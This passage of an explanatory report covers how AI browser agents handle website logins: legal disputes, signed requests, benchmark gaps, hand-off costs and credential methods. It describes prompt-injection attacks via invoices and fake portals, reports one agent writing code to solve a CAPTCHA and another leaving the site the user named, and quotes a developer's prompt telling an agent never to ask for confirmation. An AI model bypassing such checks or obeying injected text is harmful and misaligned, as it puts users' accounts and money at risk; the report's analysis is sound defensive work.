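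The view that helped Perplexity in court could therefore hurt its users elsewhere. A provider that attributes every action to the user to avoid liability for entering a website can make the same argument when the user complains about a wrong purchase. Most US states also recognize contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review, so a customer cannot assume that an unwanted order is void just because software placed it.

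Businesses have even less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumer accounts. If a prompt injection in an invoice diverts a payment to an attacker, the bank has carried out a genuine order from its customer, and the firm may still owe the supplier the money. The firm could try to recover the loss from the provider or the developer, but their contracts may limit their liability, and Smith expressly left open the question of tort claims.

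### Signed requests

Part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about identification, and there is a technical method for that. The user-agent string is a poor one because any program can send any label, as the scanner that posed as 32 different AI bots demonstrated. Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a digital signature. If the service behind the invoice agent used it, a visit to a supplier's portal would work like this:

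1. The service creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. For each request to the portal, the service uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the portal's domain name, the time and an expiry time.
3. The browser sends the signature along with the request, plus information about which key to use and where to find it.
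4. The portal, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody altered the signed text or used a different private key.
5. If the signature is valid, the portal applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, limit what it does, ask for more verification or block it.

The signature names the portal and soon expires, so someone who copies it cannot use it on another website or keep using it for long. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests for the same purpose.

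A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the service's private key. It does not prove that the account's owner agreed, since a thief who enters a stolen password through the same service would also send validly signed requests. To establish the owner's consent, the website would need something else, such as a limited access token that the owner has approved. The signature also cannot show whether the agent is following the user's instructions or an attacker's. It does not give the agent the website's permission either, because the website can recognize the agent and still block it.

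Providers have mixed incentives to sign their agents' requests, because a signature helps an honest agent get past filters that block unknown bots but also makes the agent easy to block. Perplexity avoided a plain label that would have made its agent easy for Amazon to block, so it would have had little reason to want a more reliable one. Signing probably suits a provider that expects most websites to welcome its agent, or one whose traffic comes from its own computers and is easy to recognize anyway. Signing is also harder in a browser on the user's machine, because somebody could extract the private key stored there.

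### Do legal and commercial risks explain providers' caution?

The login rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish depend mostly on how sensitive the information is, how easily the user can reverse an action and whether the user agreed. A provider concerned mainly about lawsuits from websites would probably check whether each website allows agents, but OpenAI's guidance for developers lets the agent log in to a site if the user has clearly approved it. Providers still have good reason to worry about the law. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, Power Ventures was liable for continuing after a warning letter, and for several months in 2026 the only ruling on agents in customers' accounts favored the website.

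The timing does not suggest a mainly legal explanation either. Anthropic's Chrome extension and OpenAI's Atlas both worked in signed-in accounts in 2025, before any court had ruled on Comet. OpenAI lifted its ban on logins in the cloud browser three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision, but its wording in July had already suggested that the ban was temporary. The decision is also least reassuring for companies that run browsers on their own computers, so it would be an odd reason to allow logins in the cloud browser.

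Legal risk explains some of the narrower rules better. Solving a CAPTCHA means getting past a barrier the website put up on purpose, which resembles what Amazon accused Perplexity of doing in August 2025. This could help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI restrict it, although the approval OpenAI requires comes from the user, not the website. Operator's refusal to carry out banking transactions protected users from expensive mistakes and OpenAI from disputes over who should pay for them, so security and liability are hard to separate in cases like this.

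Commercial risk probably matters most for cloud browsers. A large website can block all of a provider's customers at once, as Amazon did with Muse. Meta accepted that risk when it declined to remove Amazon. OpenAI has been more cooperative and signs its requests, even though this makes them easier to block. None of the three providers has published the internal reasoning that would show how much its lawyers influenced its decisions. On the public evidence, security explains most of the restrictions on typing passwords, while legal and commercial interests better explain which websites an agent can enter and whether it identifies itself.

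## What do login restrictions cost developers?

In July 2026, while ChatGPT's cloud browser still didn't allow logins, OpenAI suggested using it to check restaurant availability, find flights or items in stock nearby, compare products, request quotes through public forms and track a package. All of these except requesting quotes only look up information. By November, when users could sign in, OpenAI had added comparing plans inside a utility account, saving apartment listings, preparing a booking at the DMV (the US office for driver's licenses) and reconciling invoices in accounting software. Most of the added tasks use the user's own records, and some change them.

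OpenAI chose these examples to promote a product, so they don't measure demand, but they resemble what at least one early user wanted. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the change, describes several tasks that require a login. Its author hoped to hand off chores such as looking at analytics and checking whether new sponsors had booked podcast slots, and he had the agent pull data from Apple's affiliate dashboard.

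### Services without an API

A ban on logins does little harm if the agent has another way in. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job, and developers can often get an access token for a large vendor's accounting or customer-records software. But many other systems have only a login page. These may include a regional utility's billing site, a small supplier's portal, or an internal tool that somebody built for one company years ago. Computer-use agents are most useful in such systems because they need only what a person sees on the screen, so a ban does the most harm there.

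In the invoice task, the firm might have API access to its accounting software but not to any of its suppliers' portals. With logins blocked, the agent could record invoices but not collect them, so the bookkeeper would still have to visit every portal herself.

### Benchmarks that skip the login

Researchers usually compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for checking the results. Many popular benchmarks leave out the login. *WebHarbor* (2026) compares several of them. Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, never requires the agent to log in. WebArena, which runs its own copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other sites, normally logs the agent in automatically. REAL, a set of 11 replica websites, also starts with the agent signed in.

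Researchers have practical reasons for leaving login out of benchmarks. They would need test accounts on every site, and live sites may block them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests how well agents organize and present what they find. It uses Google accounts, so the researchers prepared a fresh sign-in before each task to avoid bot detection. When two of the agents, Comet and Atlas, occasionally stopped to ask the user for help, the researchers told them to continue without it. A high score on such a benchmark shows that an agent can work inside an account, but it is little evidence that the agent could have logged in.

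Some benchmark teams also remove tasks that websites make difficult. *Back to Basics* (2026) drops 20 tasks on nine websites from Online-Mind2Web because the sites blocked the researchers' network. It does not count a CAPTCHA at a login or sign-up page as a block, since the task may not need an account. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents on a desktop, keeps 295 of OSWorld's 369 tasks and leaves out those that may depend on live public services. These exclusions are sensible for comparing models fairly, but a developer whose agent has to log into 12 live portals still faces the conditions that the researchers removed.

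*WebHarbor* was an attempt to fill the gap. Its 57 contributors built offline copies of 153 websites and wrote 3,518 tasks for them, of which 1,117 (31.8 percent) require a login. They deliberately looked for tasks inside accounts, so this figure doesn't estimate how much web work requires a login. But 135 of the 153 sites had at least one task that requires a login, which shows how much a benchmark without logins can miss.

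The lack of logged-in tasks may also affect how well models learn. The *WebHarbor* team trained a small model on the copies and compared it with a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on live websites. On *WebHarbor*'s own tasks, the largest improvement was 13.3 percentage points, on tasks that require a login. Some of small models' difficulty with accounts may therefore come from a lack of practice.

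### Success rates behind a login

Having to type a user name and password into a form lowers agents' success rates relatively little. *WebHarbor* turned off WebArena's automatic login for 226 tasks and put the credentials in the task description instead. The success rates of four small models fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points (4 to 11 tasks each). One model did better on the code-hosting site GitLab when it had to log in itself, so part of the difference is probably chance.

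The strongest models can do most of this work if nothing blocks them. On a test set of 306 *WebHarbor* tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7 percent according to scripted checks and 95.4 percent according to an AI judge. These scores combine public and logged-in tasks. The tasks also run on offline copies of websites, so no website can reject the browser as a bot.

The gap between public and logged-in work has been much larger on live websites. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) tested what people with little technical skill could do with ready-made tools on 35 websites. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, and Simular.ai, an agent that specializes in operating a browser. Each tool got up to three attempts per site.

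| Type of page | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Simple public page | 100% | 100% |
| Complex public page | 57% | 100% |
| Login with a password | 20% | 63% |
| Login with an extra check, such as an emailed code | 12% | 70% |
| CAPTCHA demonstration page | 5% | 10% |

The public tasks were easier anyway, because the agent mostly had to load a page and confirm that it had loaded. The rates also do not separate logins Claude declined from logins it attempted and failed. But Simular.ai succeeded on the same login sites at least three times as often, so the websites' defenses cannot explain all of Claude's failures.

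*The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025) compares unattended agents with OpenAI's Operator assisted by a person. Its benchmark, WebBench, separates tasks that only read information from tasks that change something on the website. The best unattended agent and the assisted Operator both completed about 80 percent of the reading tasks. On tasks that changed something, success fell by 50 percent or more for the unattended agents and by about 10 percent for Operator.

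Having a person available for logins probably explains part of this difference, but the person could also help with anything else that went wrong. Tasks that change something are also longer and involve more complicated forms. One agent never managed to submit a recipe to a cooking site, a task with two login steps and a form that kept adding fields. The agents were from 2025, and current models would do better at the forms.

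WebBench has few tasks like the invoice task. According to Steel.dev, 64.4 percent of WebBench's 2,454 public tasks only involve reading information, and 1.5 percent, or about 37 tasks, involve handling files. Probably only some of those 37 involve downloading a document from an account.

### How many failures come from the login?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, give one of the few counts. They tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing an order or filling in an application, on 144 live websites. Software blocked the final request so that no order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent. The researchers then examined 26 of its failures by hand:

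- In 8, a bot check stopped the agent.
- In 7, the agent stopped just before the final submission.
- In 5, the agent got stuck at a login or sign-up page.

The others had different causes, such as choosing the wrong product, and some failures had more than one cause. Login pages therefore played a part in about 19 percent of the sample. With only 26 cases, the true share for this model could easily be half or twice that. The figure is probably too low for live websites in general, because the researchers left out tasks with unavoidable phone codes or government ID checks. Newer models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.6, but they still can't receive codes sent to someone else's phone.

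The count does not show how many of the five failures resulted from a provider's rule rather than, say, a missing password. Skyvern, which sells browser agents and helped create the WebBench benchmark, lists login problems as infrastructure failures in *Web Bench*, its announcement of the results, and gives the example of Google detecting a bot. Google's bot detection would remain even if every AI provider lifted its restrictions.

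Estimates of how often websites block agents also vary widely. The *WebHarbor* team found that bot detection blocked about 38 percent of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, while *Back to Basics* removed fewer than 7 percent of the same tasks. The two teams used different networks and definitions of a block, so developers would have to test the portals their agents need. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), GPT-5 completed 48.3 percent of simulated chores but only 31.4 percent of 70 chores on real websites. The real chores were different tasks, so blocking may explain only some of the gap.

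A blocked agent also costs money while it keeps trying. In *ClawBench*, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions in successful runs and 120 in failed ones, and an average run cost $7.51. On the document site Overleaf, it spent part of its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA. Another model, GLM-5, couldn't get past a bot check on the property site Zillow and moved to a different site, although the user had asked for Zillow. A harness that stops the run when it recognizes a login page or bot check would avoid much of this cost.

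### What developers report

Developers' posts give examples of these problems but can't show how common they are. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present*, a developer describes an agent that got stuck while trying to ask for permission.

OpenAI's API handled some risky actions by attaching a safety check to the model's next action. The developer's harness then acknowledged the check so that the run could continue. In this case, the model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the list of safety checks was empty, so the harness had nothing to acknowledge. When the developer repeated the request, the API marked the task as completed and the run ended.

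A second developer had a similar problem, where the request for confirmation appeared only in the text of the answer. A third had solved it by adding this to the prompt: "Never ask for confirmation. Proceed till you complete the given task." Nobody suggested showing the question to the user and sending back the reply as an ordinary message. That might have worked, and it would have kept the confirmation step.

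The model in that thread was the preview version of Operator's model, and OpenAI has since changed its API. But developers who build on a model still have to provide more of the login process than users of a consumer product do. OpenAI's current guide makes the developer's application responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup. The application also needs a way to reach the user when a website requires a code. In October 2025, someone asked on OpenAI's forum how to set up an agent for a client with credentials and two-factor authentication, and the forum's list of threads shows no replies.

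Prism, a company that logs agents in to websites for its customers, wrote when it launched that every company it saw had needed to build its own system for handling one-time codes and other second factors. Prism sells a remedy, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. One of its first customers was Casco, whose agent tests the security of other companies' websites. If the agent couldn't log in, Casco could test only the parts of a website that anyone can see.

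A hand-off can also fail because the user doesn't know where to log in. In August 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported such a case in *Agent opens links via open_resource (Chrome Beta) then asks for forum login*. The agent had opened some pages in the user's own browser, where the user was signed in. It was also using a separate browser inside the editor, where the user was not signed in. It asked the user to log in without saying which browser it meant. The two browsers kept separate cookies, so logging in to the wrong one would not have helped.

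The hand-off worked poorly at first even in OpenAI's own product. The MacStories reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on his Mac, where the controls froze or the login panel failed to appear. He signed in to two sites on his iPhone, one after several CAPTCHAs. The agent then collected the data he wanted, and he stayed signed in when he went back to the Mac. He called the agent's work after login "fantastic" but found logging in too frustrating.

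### The time cost of a hand-off

A hand-off takes some of the user's time at every login. The total for a month is:

accounts × sign-ins per account × minutes per sign-in

Suppose a larger firm than in the earlier example buys from 40 suppliers, each with its own portal, and the bookkeeper needs two minutes to notice a login request, find the password, enter it and copy a code from her phone. These numbers are illustrative.

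| Sign-ins per portal | Sign-ins per month | Bookkeeper's time |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 40 | 80 minutes |
| Once a week, for four weeks | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Every working day, for 22 days | 880 | 29 hours 20 minutes |

How often the bookkeeper has to log in again matters far more than the first login. Even if a better sign-in form cut each login to one minute, daily logins would still take almost 15 hours a month. If sessions lasted a week instead of a day, the bookkeeper would save 24 hours a month with the same form.

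Short sessions add sign-ins only if the agent returns often. An agent that collects invoices once a month needs 40 sign-ins each time, whether a session lasts an hour or three weeks. If the agent instead checks every day for new invoices or late deliveries, and sessions expire overnight, it needs another 40 sign-ins each morning.

How much the firm saves also depends on how long the work takes by hand. If the bookkeeper takes three minutes to collect an invoice herself and spends two of them signing in, an agent that hands the login to her saves only one minute per portal. In the monthly run, that is 40 minutes out of two hours, minus the time she spends checking the agent's work. For a task that takes half an hour after login, such as comparing a year of utility bills, the two minutes spent signing in hardly matter.

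The formula leaves out waiting time. If an agent starts at midnight and finds that the first portal's session has expired, it may get nothing done until the bookkeeper arrives. If it then works through the portals one at a time, it may interrupt her 40 times during the morning. A developer can reduce the waiting and interruptions by having the harness check all the sessions first, so that she can do the necessary logins in one sitting.

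The developer has less control over how long sessions last, because the website sets when they expire. Longer sessions give an attacker more time to misuse the account, so keeping them short may be justified.

### Do strict limits push people towards riskier habits?

People who cannot log an agent in through the approved method might paste the password into the prompt, turn off confirmations or switch to an agent with fewer safeguards. If many people did this, a strict rule could make accounts less safe overall.

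A developer on OpenAI's forum told the model never to ask for confirmation. This stopped the agent from stalling, but the instruction applied to everything the agent did, including sending messages and making purchases, so it may have removed a main protection against the model's mistakes.

Developers can also avoid repeated hand-offs by running an agent in their everyday browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* describes how the company's coding agent pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it. The agent also shares the browser's existing logins, so it meets fewer login pages when users are already signed in to their accounts. But a hostile page that takes control of the agent can then reach all of those accounts.

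Safer methods can also fail. In August 2026, a user wrote in *Give Claude access without giving up your credentials*, a thread on 1Password's forum, that the connection between Claude and the password manager failed as soon as they clicked "Connect". Somebody in that position might wait for a fix, log in by hand, or take the easiest option and give Claude the password.

Passwords also end up in prompts where logins are allowed, as Anthropic's advice to developers shows. Bhardwaj and colleagues put test-account passwords in prompts when they imitated ordinary users. A permissive rule can therefore lead to the same habit if users have no safe way to enter the password. Some people will respond to a strict limit by doing the task themselves, which takes time but creates no new risk.

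None of these benchmarks or forum threads measures how often restrictions lead to riskier behavior. OpenAI could partly answer this by comparing how many users pasted passwords into ChatGPT before and after 25 August 2026, when the cloud browser began accepting logins. The result would be hard to interpret because pasting a password did not let the cloud browser log in before that date, so anyone determined to automate a login would have gone to another product. To detect that, researchers would have to follow the same people across several tools and record what they did after an agent refused.

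## How can an agent use an account without seeing the password?

The easiest way to get an agent into an account is still to paste the password into the prompt. Copes calls this "the worst option" in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* and would do it only with a throwaway account on a test server. Putting the password in a settings file is no safer if the agent can read the file.

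At least five other methods keep the password away from the model. The bookkeeper can sign in and leave the agent a saved session. The harness can type in a stored password and give the model only a name for it. A provider can offer a separate sign-in form, or a password manager can fill in the login. Some services issue a limited access token, so the agent doesn't need the login page.

Passkeys complicate several of these methods because they leave no password for a person or a harness to type. A passkey replaces the password with a private key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the key, usually after a fingerprint or face check, and the website verifies the signature.

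### Saved sessions

With a saved session, the invoice task works like this:

1. The bookkeeper opens the browser that the agent will use and signs in to each supplier's portal, completing any second factor or passkey check herself.
2. The browser stores a session cookie for each portal, and the harness saves the cookies.
3. At the next run, the harness loads the cookies into a new browser, and the agent starts out signed in.
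4. If a session has expired, the agent reaches a login page and has to wait for the bookkeeper.

Steel, which rents cloud browsers to developers, supports this method. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* explains that a developer can pass a saved "session context" when starting a browser, so the agent can reuse the saved cookies across runs. Steel's sample code automatically approves any safety check that OpenAI attaches to an action. Steel says this is fine for a demonstration but tells developers to read each check before the agent acts on a real account. If a developer adds a saved login without changing that setting, the agent will work in real accounts with nobody reading the warnings.

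Consumers can let an agent use a separate browser or their own. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser keeps its own logins, while a Chrome extension uses the person's existing profile, including its cookies and open tabs. The separate browser suits the invoice task better because the bookkeeper can sign in to the twelve portals and nothing else.

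The model never receives the password and normally doesn't see the cookies. But if it controls the browser by writing scripts, it may be able to read the cookies unless the developer prevents this. Whoever stores the cookies has to protect them like passwords.

A person can log in and let the harness reuse the session cookies. This works with every kind of login because a person completes it, and the agent can then run unattended until the sessions expire. The method may become less useful as websites adopt cookies tied to a key on one device, since those would stop working when the harness moves them to another computer. Some websites also reject automated browsers even when the login is valid, and some developers respond by making their browsers look like human visitors.

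To revoke access, the bookkeeper should sign out at the portal itself, preferably on all devices if it offers that option. Deleting the saved cookies removes only that copy of them. Changing the password ends existing sessions on some websites but not on others.

### Placeholders for stored passwords

A harness can also store the password and give the model only a placeholder, such as the word PASSWORD. When the model reaches the password box, it outputs a command to type the placeholder. The harness types the real password instead, then returns a screenshot in which the box shows dots.

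Anchor Browser's *Gemini Computer Use* describes a service of this kind for agents running on Google's models. The developer supplies "secret values" under names such as EMAIL and PASSWORD, and Anchor Browser says it never exposes the values to the model. Developers can also limit a secret to a particular domain, so the harness won't type the supplier's password on another website.

The domain limit does not prevent every leak. A hostile instruction in an invoice could cause the model to type PASSWORD into the portal's "message to supplier" box. Because the domain is correct, the harness would enter the real password, the box would show it in plain text, and the model would receive it in the next screenshot. To prevent this, the harness could enter passwords only in password fields. It also has to keep the real password out of its logs and the results it returns.

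Some second factors work without a person. Many websites accept codes that an app calculates from a shared secret and the current time, and a harness that stores the secret can calculate them too. This is convenient for a monthly run at midnight, but anyone who breaks into the harness gets both factors. A code sent by text message still requires access to the phone, and a placeholder can't replace a passkey.

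Of the methods that use a login page, this one suits unattended work best, because the harness can log in again whenever a session expires. It also requires the most trust in the developer, who holds a password that works at any time without anyone's approval. Deleting the stored password stops that harness from logging in again, but it doesn't end an open session or disable other copies of the password. If the agent has its own login at the supplier, as Anthropic recommends for browser agents, the firm can close that login without locking out the bookkeeper.

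### Secure sign-in forms

In ChatGPT Work, the user types the password, but not into the conversation. OpenAI describes a process that, for the invoice task, would go as follows:

1. ChatGPT reaches a supplier's login page in the cloud browser and pauses.
2. A second model reviews the sign-in request, and where the information will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the bookkeeper the website's address and a preview of the form. She can inspect the live page before continuing.
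4. She types her username and password into the secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser.
5. If the portal wants a one-time code, she enters that as well.
6. ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session, which stays available for later tasks.

OpenAI says that the model cannot see the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them. But the password still reaches a computer that OpenAI provides, because the remote browser runs there and has to receive the password to submit it. The bookkeeper still has to trust OpenAI's computers with her password for the few seconds a login takes, and with the logged-in session for much longer. Notebookcheck points out that the session sits on a machine the user can't see and may be in use while her own laptop is shut.

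The form works for passwords and codes, but the bookkeeper can't type in a passkey stored on her laptop, so she would probably need another login method that the portal accepts.

ChatGPT can work unattended until the session ends, then has to wait for her. She can revoke its access to one portal by clearing that portal's data in the cloud browser settings, which signs the browser out. This may not cancel the session on the supplier's side, so if she suspects somebody has copied the session, she should also end it at the portal.

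### Credential brokers

With a broker, the bookkeeper doesn't have to type her password. The broker is usually a password manager that already stores her logins, so she only has to approve their use. Three integrations show how much the approval can vary.

#### 1Password for Claude

Constantin (2026), in *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, reported the launch of 1Password for Claude on 16 July. In 1Password's account of the design, a login to a supplier's portal has these steps:

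1. When Claude's desktop app first connects, 1Password checks the app's digital signature to confirm that Anthropic published it. The bookkeeper then confirms the pairing.
2. At the portal's login page, Claude asks for a login, naming the website and sometimes giving a reason. 1Password treats the request as an untrusted claim, which it uses only to find matching logins and to display to the user.
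3. The bookkeeper sees the suggested login. She can approve it, choose another, add more or refuse.
4. The 1Password app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to its browser extension on the same Mac.
5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, but only if the page matches a website saved with it, and submits the form.
6. If the submission fails, the extension clears everything it filled in. Claude then resumes reading the page.

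Claude receives the name of each approved login, its username, the websites saved with it, and whether the login attempt succeeded. The password never travels through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers, which is an advantage over a form that sends it to a remote browser. The extension keeps approved logins encrypted in memory and never writes them to disk.

While Claude controls a tab, 1Password also hides its own buttons and suggestions there, so that the agent can't click one and fill in a login that nobody approved. 1Password says that the user can't use the extension to sign in to other websites during that time. To use it again, she has to close Claude's group of tabs.

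1Password acknowledges several remaining risks. Malicious software with enough access to the Mac could interfere with the process. Once the extension submits a password, the website has it, and any script running on the login page may have it too. 1Password also relies on Claude's app to identify its own sessions accurately. A compromised app could request logins, although the bookkeeper would still have to approve each release. The promise that Claude stops reading the page presumably also depends on Anthropic's software, which controls when Claude reads it.

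The integration can fill in time-based one-time codes saved in 1Password. It does not support passkeys and may not work on websites that use "Sign in with Google" or a similar button. 1Password suggests the right login only if the saved address exactly matches the login page's address.

Approvals don't carry over to a new agent session, so the bookkeeper has to be at her computer at the start of every run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 1Password can cover several websites within one task without repeated login requests, and the approval prompt lets the user add more logins. She could plausibly approve all twelve portals at once instead of staying to approve each one. The approved logins stay available until the task ends or the browser closes, for at most nine hours.

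For the firm with 40 suppliers and daily sign-ins, this could cut the bookkeeper's time from more than 29 hours a month to 44 minutes, if one two-minute approval on each of the 22 working days covered all 40 portals. Codes sent by text message would take extra time, because 1Password cannot fill them in.

#### Google Password Manager

Google's agent in Chrome can use Google Password Manager, which does not share the passwords with the agent. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists fetching receipts as a suggested task, which is similar to the invoice task.

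Unlike 1Password, Chrome keeps a list of websites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, and a website stays on the list until the user deletes it. The bookkeeper would therefore approve each portal once, rather than at every run. This is more convenient, but a hostile page that takes control of the agent months later might be able to make it log in without further approval.

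Google doesn't explain how the agent handles one-time codes or passkeys, but the user can take over at any point and complete the step. Google describes monitoring as the most important protection, so it does not intend the saved permissions for unsupervised work. A subscriber to its AI Pro plan can start up to 20 tasks a day. A firm with a dozen suppliers could run one task per portal, but a firm with 40 would have to combine portals in a single task or pay for a higher plan.

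#### 1Password for Agents

In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader platform for agents from several companies. Each agent proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent needs and why, then approves or refuses on her own device. This helps when the agent runs on a remote computer, because the person with the password is somewhere else.

1Password had built the remote version for developers a year earlier. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* describes an encrypted channel between the device where the user approves the request and the browser the agent controls. According to ITdaily's *1Password Reduces AI Login Risks with Agentic Autofill*, administrators choose which logins an agent may use and when. A firm could give its invoice agent the twelve supplier logins but not the owner's bank login.

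1Password says that how often users have to approve access on the new platform may vary by integration, so the strict rule for Claude, which requires a new prompt for every task, may not apply to Meta's Muse. A broker also can't get an agent into a website that doesn't allow it, and Amazon doesn't allow Muse.

### Why the web address matters

Suppose a malicious invoice sends the agent to a fake copy of a supplier's portal, with the same logo and layout. The agent asks for the login for the supplier's portal, and the bookkeeper, who has approved the same request many times, approves it again. A broker that fills in whatever the user approves would then type the password into the attacker's page, even though the model never saw it.

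The broker therefore has to compare the page's actual address with the one saved with the login. An attacker can copy a portal's appearance but can't normally put the copy at the portal's address. The comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on what the page displays. Passkeys have the same protection built in, because the browser will use a passkey only with the website it belongs to.

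However, the saved address has to be right. When 1Password doesn't suggest the correct login because the addresses differ, it tells users to edit the saved address and try again. This is reasonable advice if a supplier has moved its login page, but somebody in a hurry might also follow it on a fake page and add the attacker's address to a trusted login.

OpenAI's secure form has no saved address to compare because the user types the password by hand. Instead, the second model looks for signs of deception in the request and its destination. It can assess a website the user has never visited, and it might detect a suspicious page that would pass an address check, such as a fake form on a supplier's hacked website. But it can also make mistakes that an exact comparison can't, and OpenAI doesn't give an error rate.

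The address and preview that OpenAI shows give the user a second chance to catch a mistake. They should also help against Kokatsu's fake browser window, because a page should not be able to change the address that ChatGPT displays next to its own form.

### Available integrations

1Password's October announcement described partnerships at different stages in much the same language, so readers could easily mistake a planned integration for one already available. One example is ChatGPT's dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer. 1Password listed dots among its partners in October, but Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reported on 2 December that they could "now" sign in with 1Password or ChatGPT's own Password Manager. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) adds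 that the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone also works.

*1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) named Muse and Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceX's AI division, as the first agents to connect to the new platform. Claude Duet, Anthropic's assistant for teams, was to follow. In 1Password's announcement, an Anthropic executive said 1Password would complete Duet's logins "soon".

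| Integration | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Secure form in ChatGPT Work | Available on some websites | August 2026 |
| Google Password Manager with Gemini in Chrome | Gradual release | 2026 |
| 1Password for Claude | Beta on paid plans, Mac only | July 2026 |
| 1Password with Browserbase, for developers | Early access | October 2025 |
| 1Password with Muse and Grok Bot | Release began | October 2026 |
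| 1Password or ChatGPT Password Manager with dots | Available on supported websites | 2 December 2026 |
| 1Password with Claude Duet | Announced | October 2026 |
| 1Password with Perplexity, Browser Use and others | Partnership announced | October 2026 |

An available integration may still not work with a particular website, and Xcelcor notes that OpenAI has not published a list of the websites that dots support. Xcelcor also found no instructions for removing a login from ChatGPT Password Manager, although users can disconnect 1Password in the settings. Disconnecting 1Password would stop new logins, but a dot that is already signed in stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

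OpenAI says it does not keep a password that the user types into the secure form, but a password manager has to store the login somewhere for next time. A user who chooses ChatGPT Password Manager is presumably trusting OpenAI with stored passwords as well as sessions.

### Access tokens and connectors

An OAuth access token avoids the login page. Suppose the firm's accounting software offers a programming interface and lets users grant access to parts of an account. The setup would go like this:

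1. The bookkeeper clicks "Connect" in the agent's settings, and her own browser opens the accounting company's website.
2. She signs in there with her password, second factor or passkey. The agent takes no part in this.
3. The website lists what the agent wants to do, such as "read suppliers" and "create draft invoices", and she agrees.
4. The accounting company gives the harness an access token for those actions. It may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.
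5. When the agent wants to record an invoice, it asks the harness to do so. The harness attaches the token to a request and sends it to the accounting company's server.

The model needs to see only the data that comes back, so the harness can keep the token out of its reach.

Second factors and passkeys still work because the bookkeeper uses them in her normal browser. The agent can run unattended for months without another login if the service allows long-lived refresh tokens. She can end the agent's access by removing it from the list of connected applications in her account. The service may still accept an access token it has already issued until that token expires, so short-lived access tokens are safer.

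OpenAI calls this kind of connection a connected app in ChatGPT, and recommends using one instead of the cloud browser when the app can do the task. In August 2026, OpenAI also began letting events in a connected app, such as a new Gmail message, start a task. If a supplier emails its invoices, the agent could record each one as it arrives without using the supplier's portal.

Users can share a scheduled ChatGPT task. The recipient gets an independent copy and has to connect their own apps, so a bookkeeper can share her invoice routine with a colleague without giving them access to her accounts. She could not do this if the prompt contained her password.

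If the suppliers' portals have no such interface, the firm can use a token for the accounting software and a broker or saved sessions for the portals. This puts the strictest limits on the account where the agent has to make changes.

### The methods compared

The table applies each method to the invoice task. For brokers, the details depend on the product.

| Method | Who holds the secret | What the model sees | Second factors and passkeys | Unattended runs | How to revoke access |
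|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved session | The user keeps the password; whoever runs the browser holds the session cookie | Signed-in pages; possibly cookies if it can run scripts | The user completes any kind | Yes, until the session expires | Sign out at the website, then delete saved cookies |
| Placeholder | The developer's harness | The placeholder and the username, unless that is a placeholder too | The harness can calculate time-based codes; text messages and passkeys need another method | Yes, including new logins | Delete the stored password, end open sessions and change the password |
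| Secure form | The user; the remote browser receives the password at login | Signed-in pages, but not the username or password typed into the form | The user enters codes; passkeys may not work | Yes, until the session expires | Clear the website's data in the cloud browser |
| Credential broker | The password manager | Usually which login it used, but not the password | 1Password for Claude fills in time-based codes but not passkeys | Limited; 1Password for Claude needs approval in each agent session, while Chrome remembers permission | Remove the permission or disconnect the broker, then end open sessions |
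| Access token | The harness holds the token; the user keeps the password | Data that the token allows the harness to fetch | The user completes any kind on the service's own website | Yes, while the service keeps renewing the token | Remove the agent from the account's connected applications |

A token is the best choice when the service offers one with suitable limits. For a portal with only a login page, the choice depends mainly on whether somebody will be present during the run. A broker that requires approval suits a run that the bookkeeper starts in the morning. A midnight run needs either a session that lasts long enough or a harness that holds the password. If the harness holds the password, the agent should have its own restricted login.

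### Agent identity and delegated authority

When an agent uses a login page, the supplier's records normally show only that the bookkeeper signed in. If an invoice later disappears, the supplier can't tell whether she or the agent deleted it. Web Bot Auth can identify the service that operates the agent, but it does not prove that the bookkeeper gave permission.

1Password has solved a small part of this problem on the user's own computer. Each time Claude starts an agent session, 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session only, and the session must prove it has those keys whenever it requests a login. One session therefore can't use a login that the bookkeeper approved for another. 1Password compares this to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for a user's identity to another. However, the session's identity works only within 1Password, and the supplier never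 sees it.

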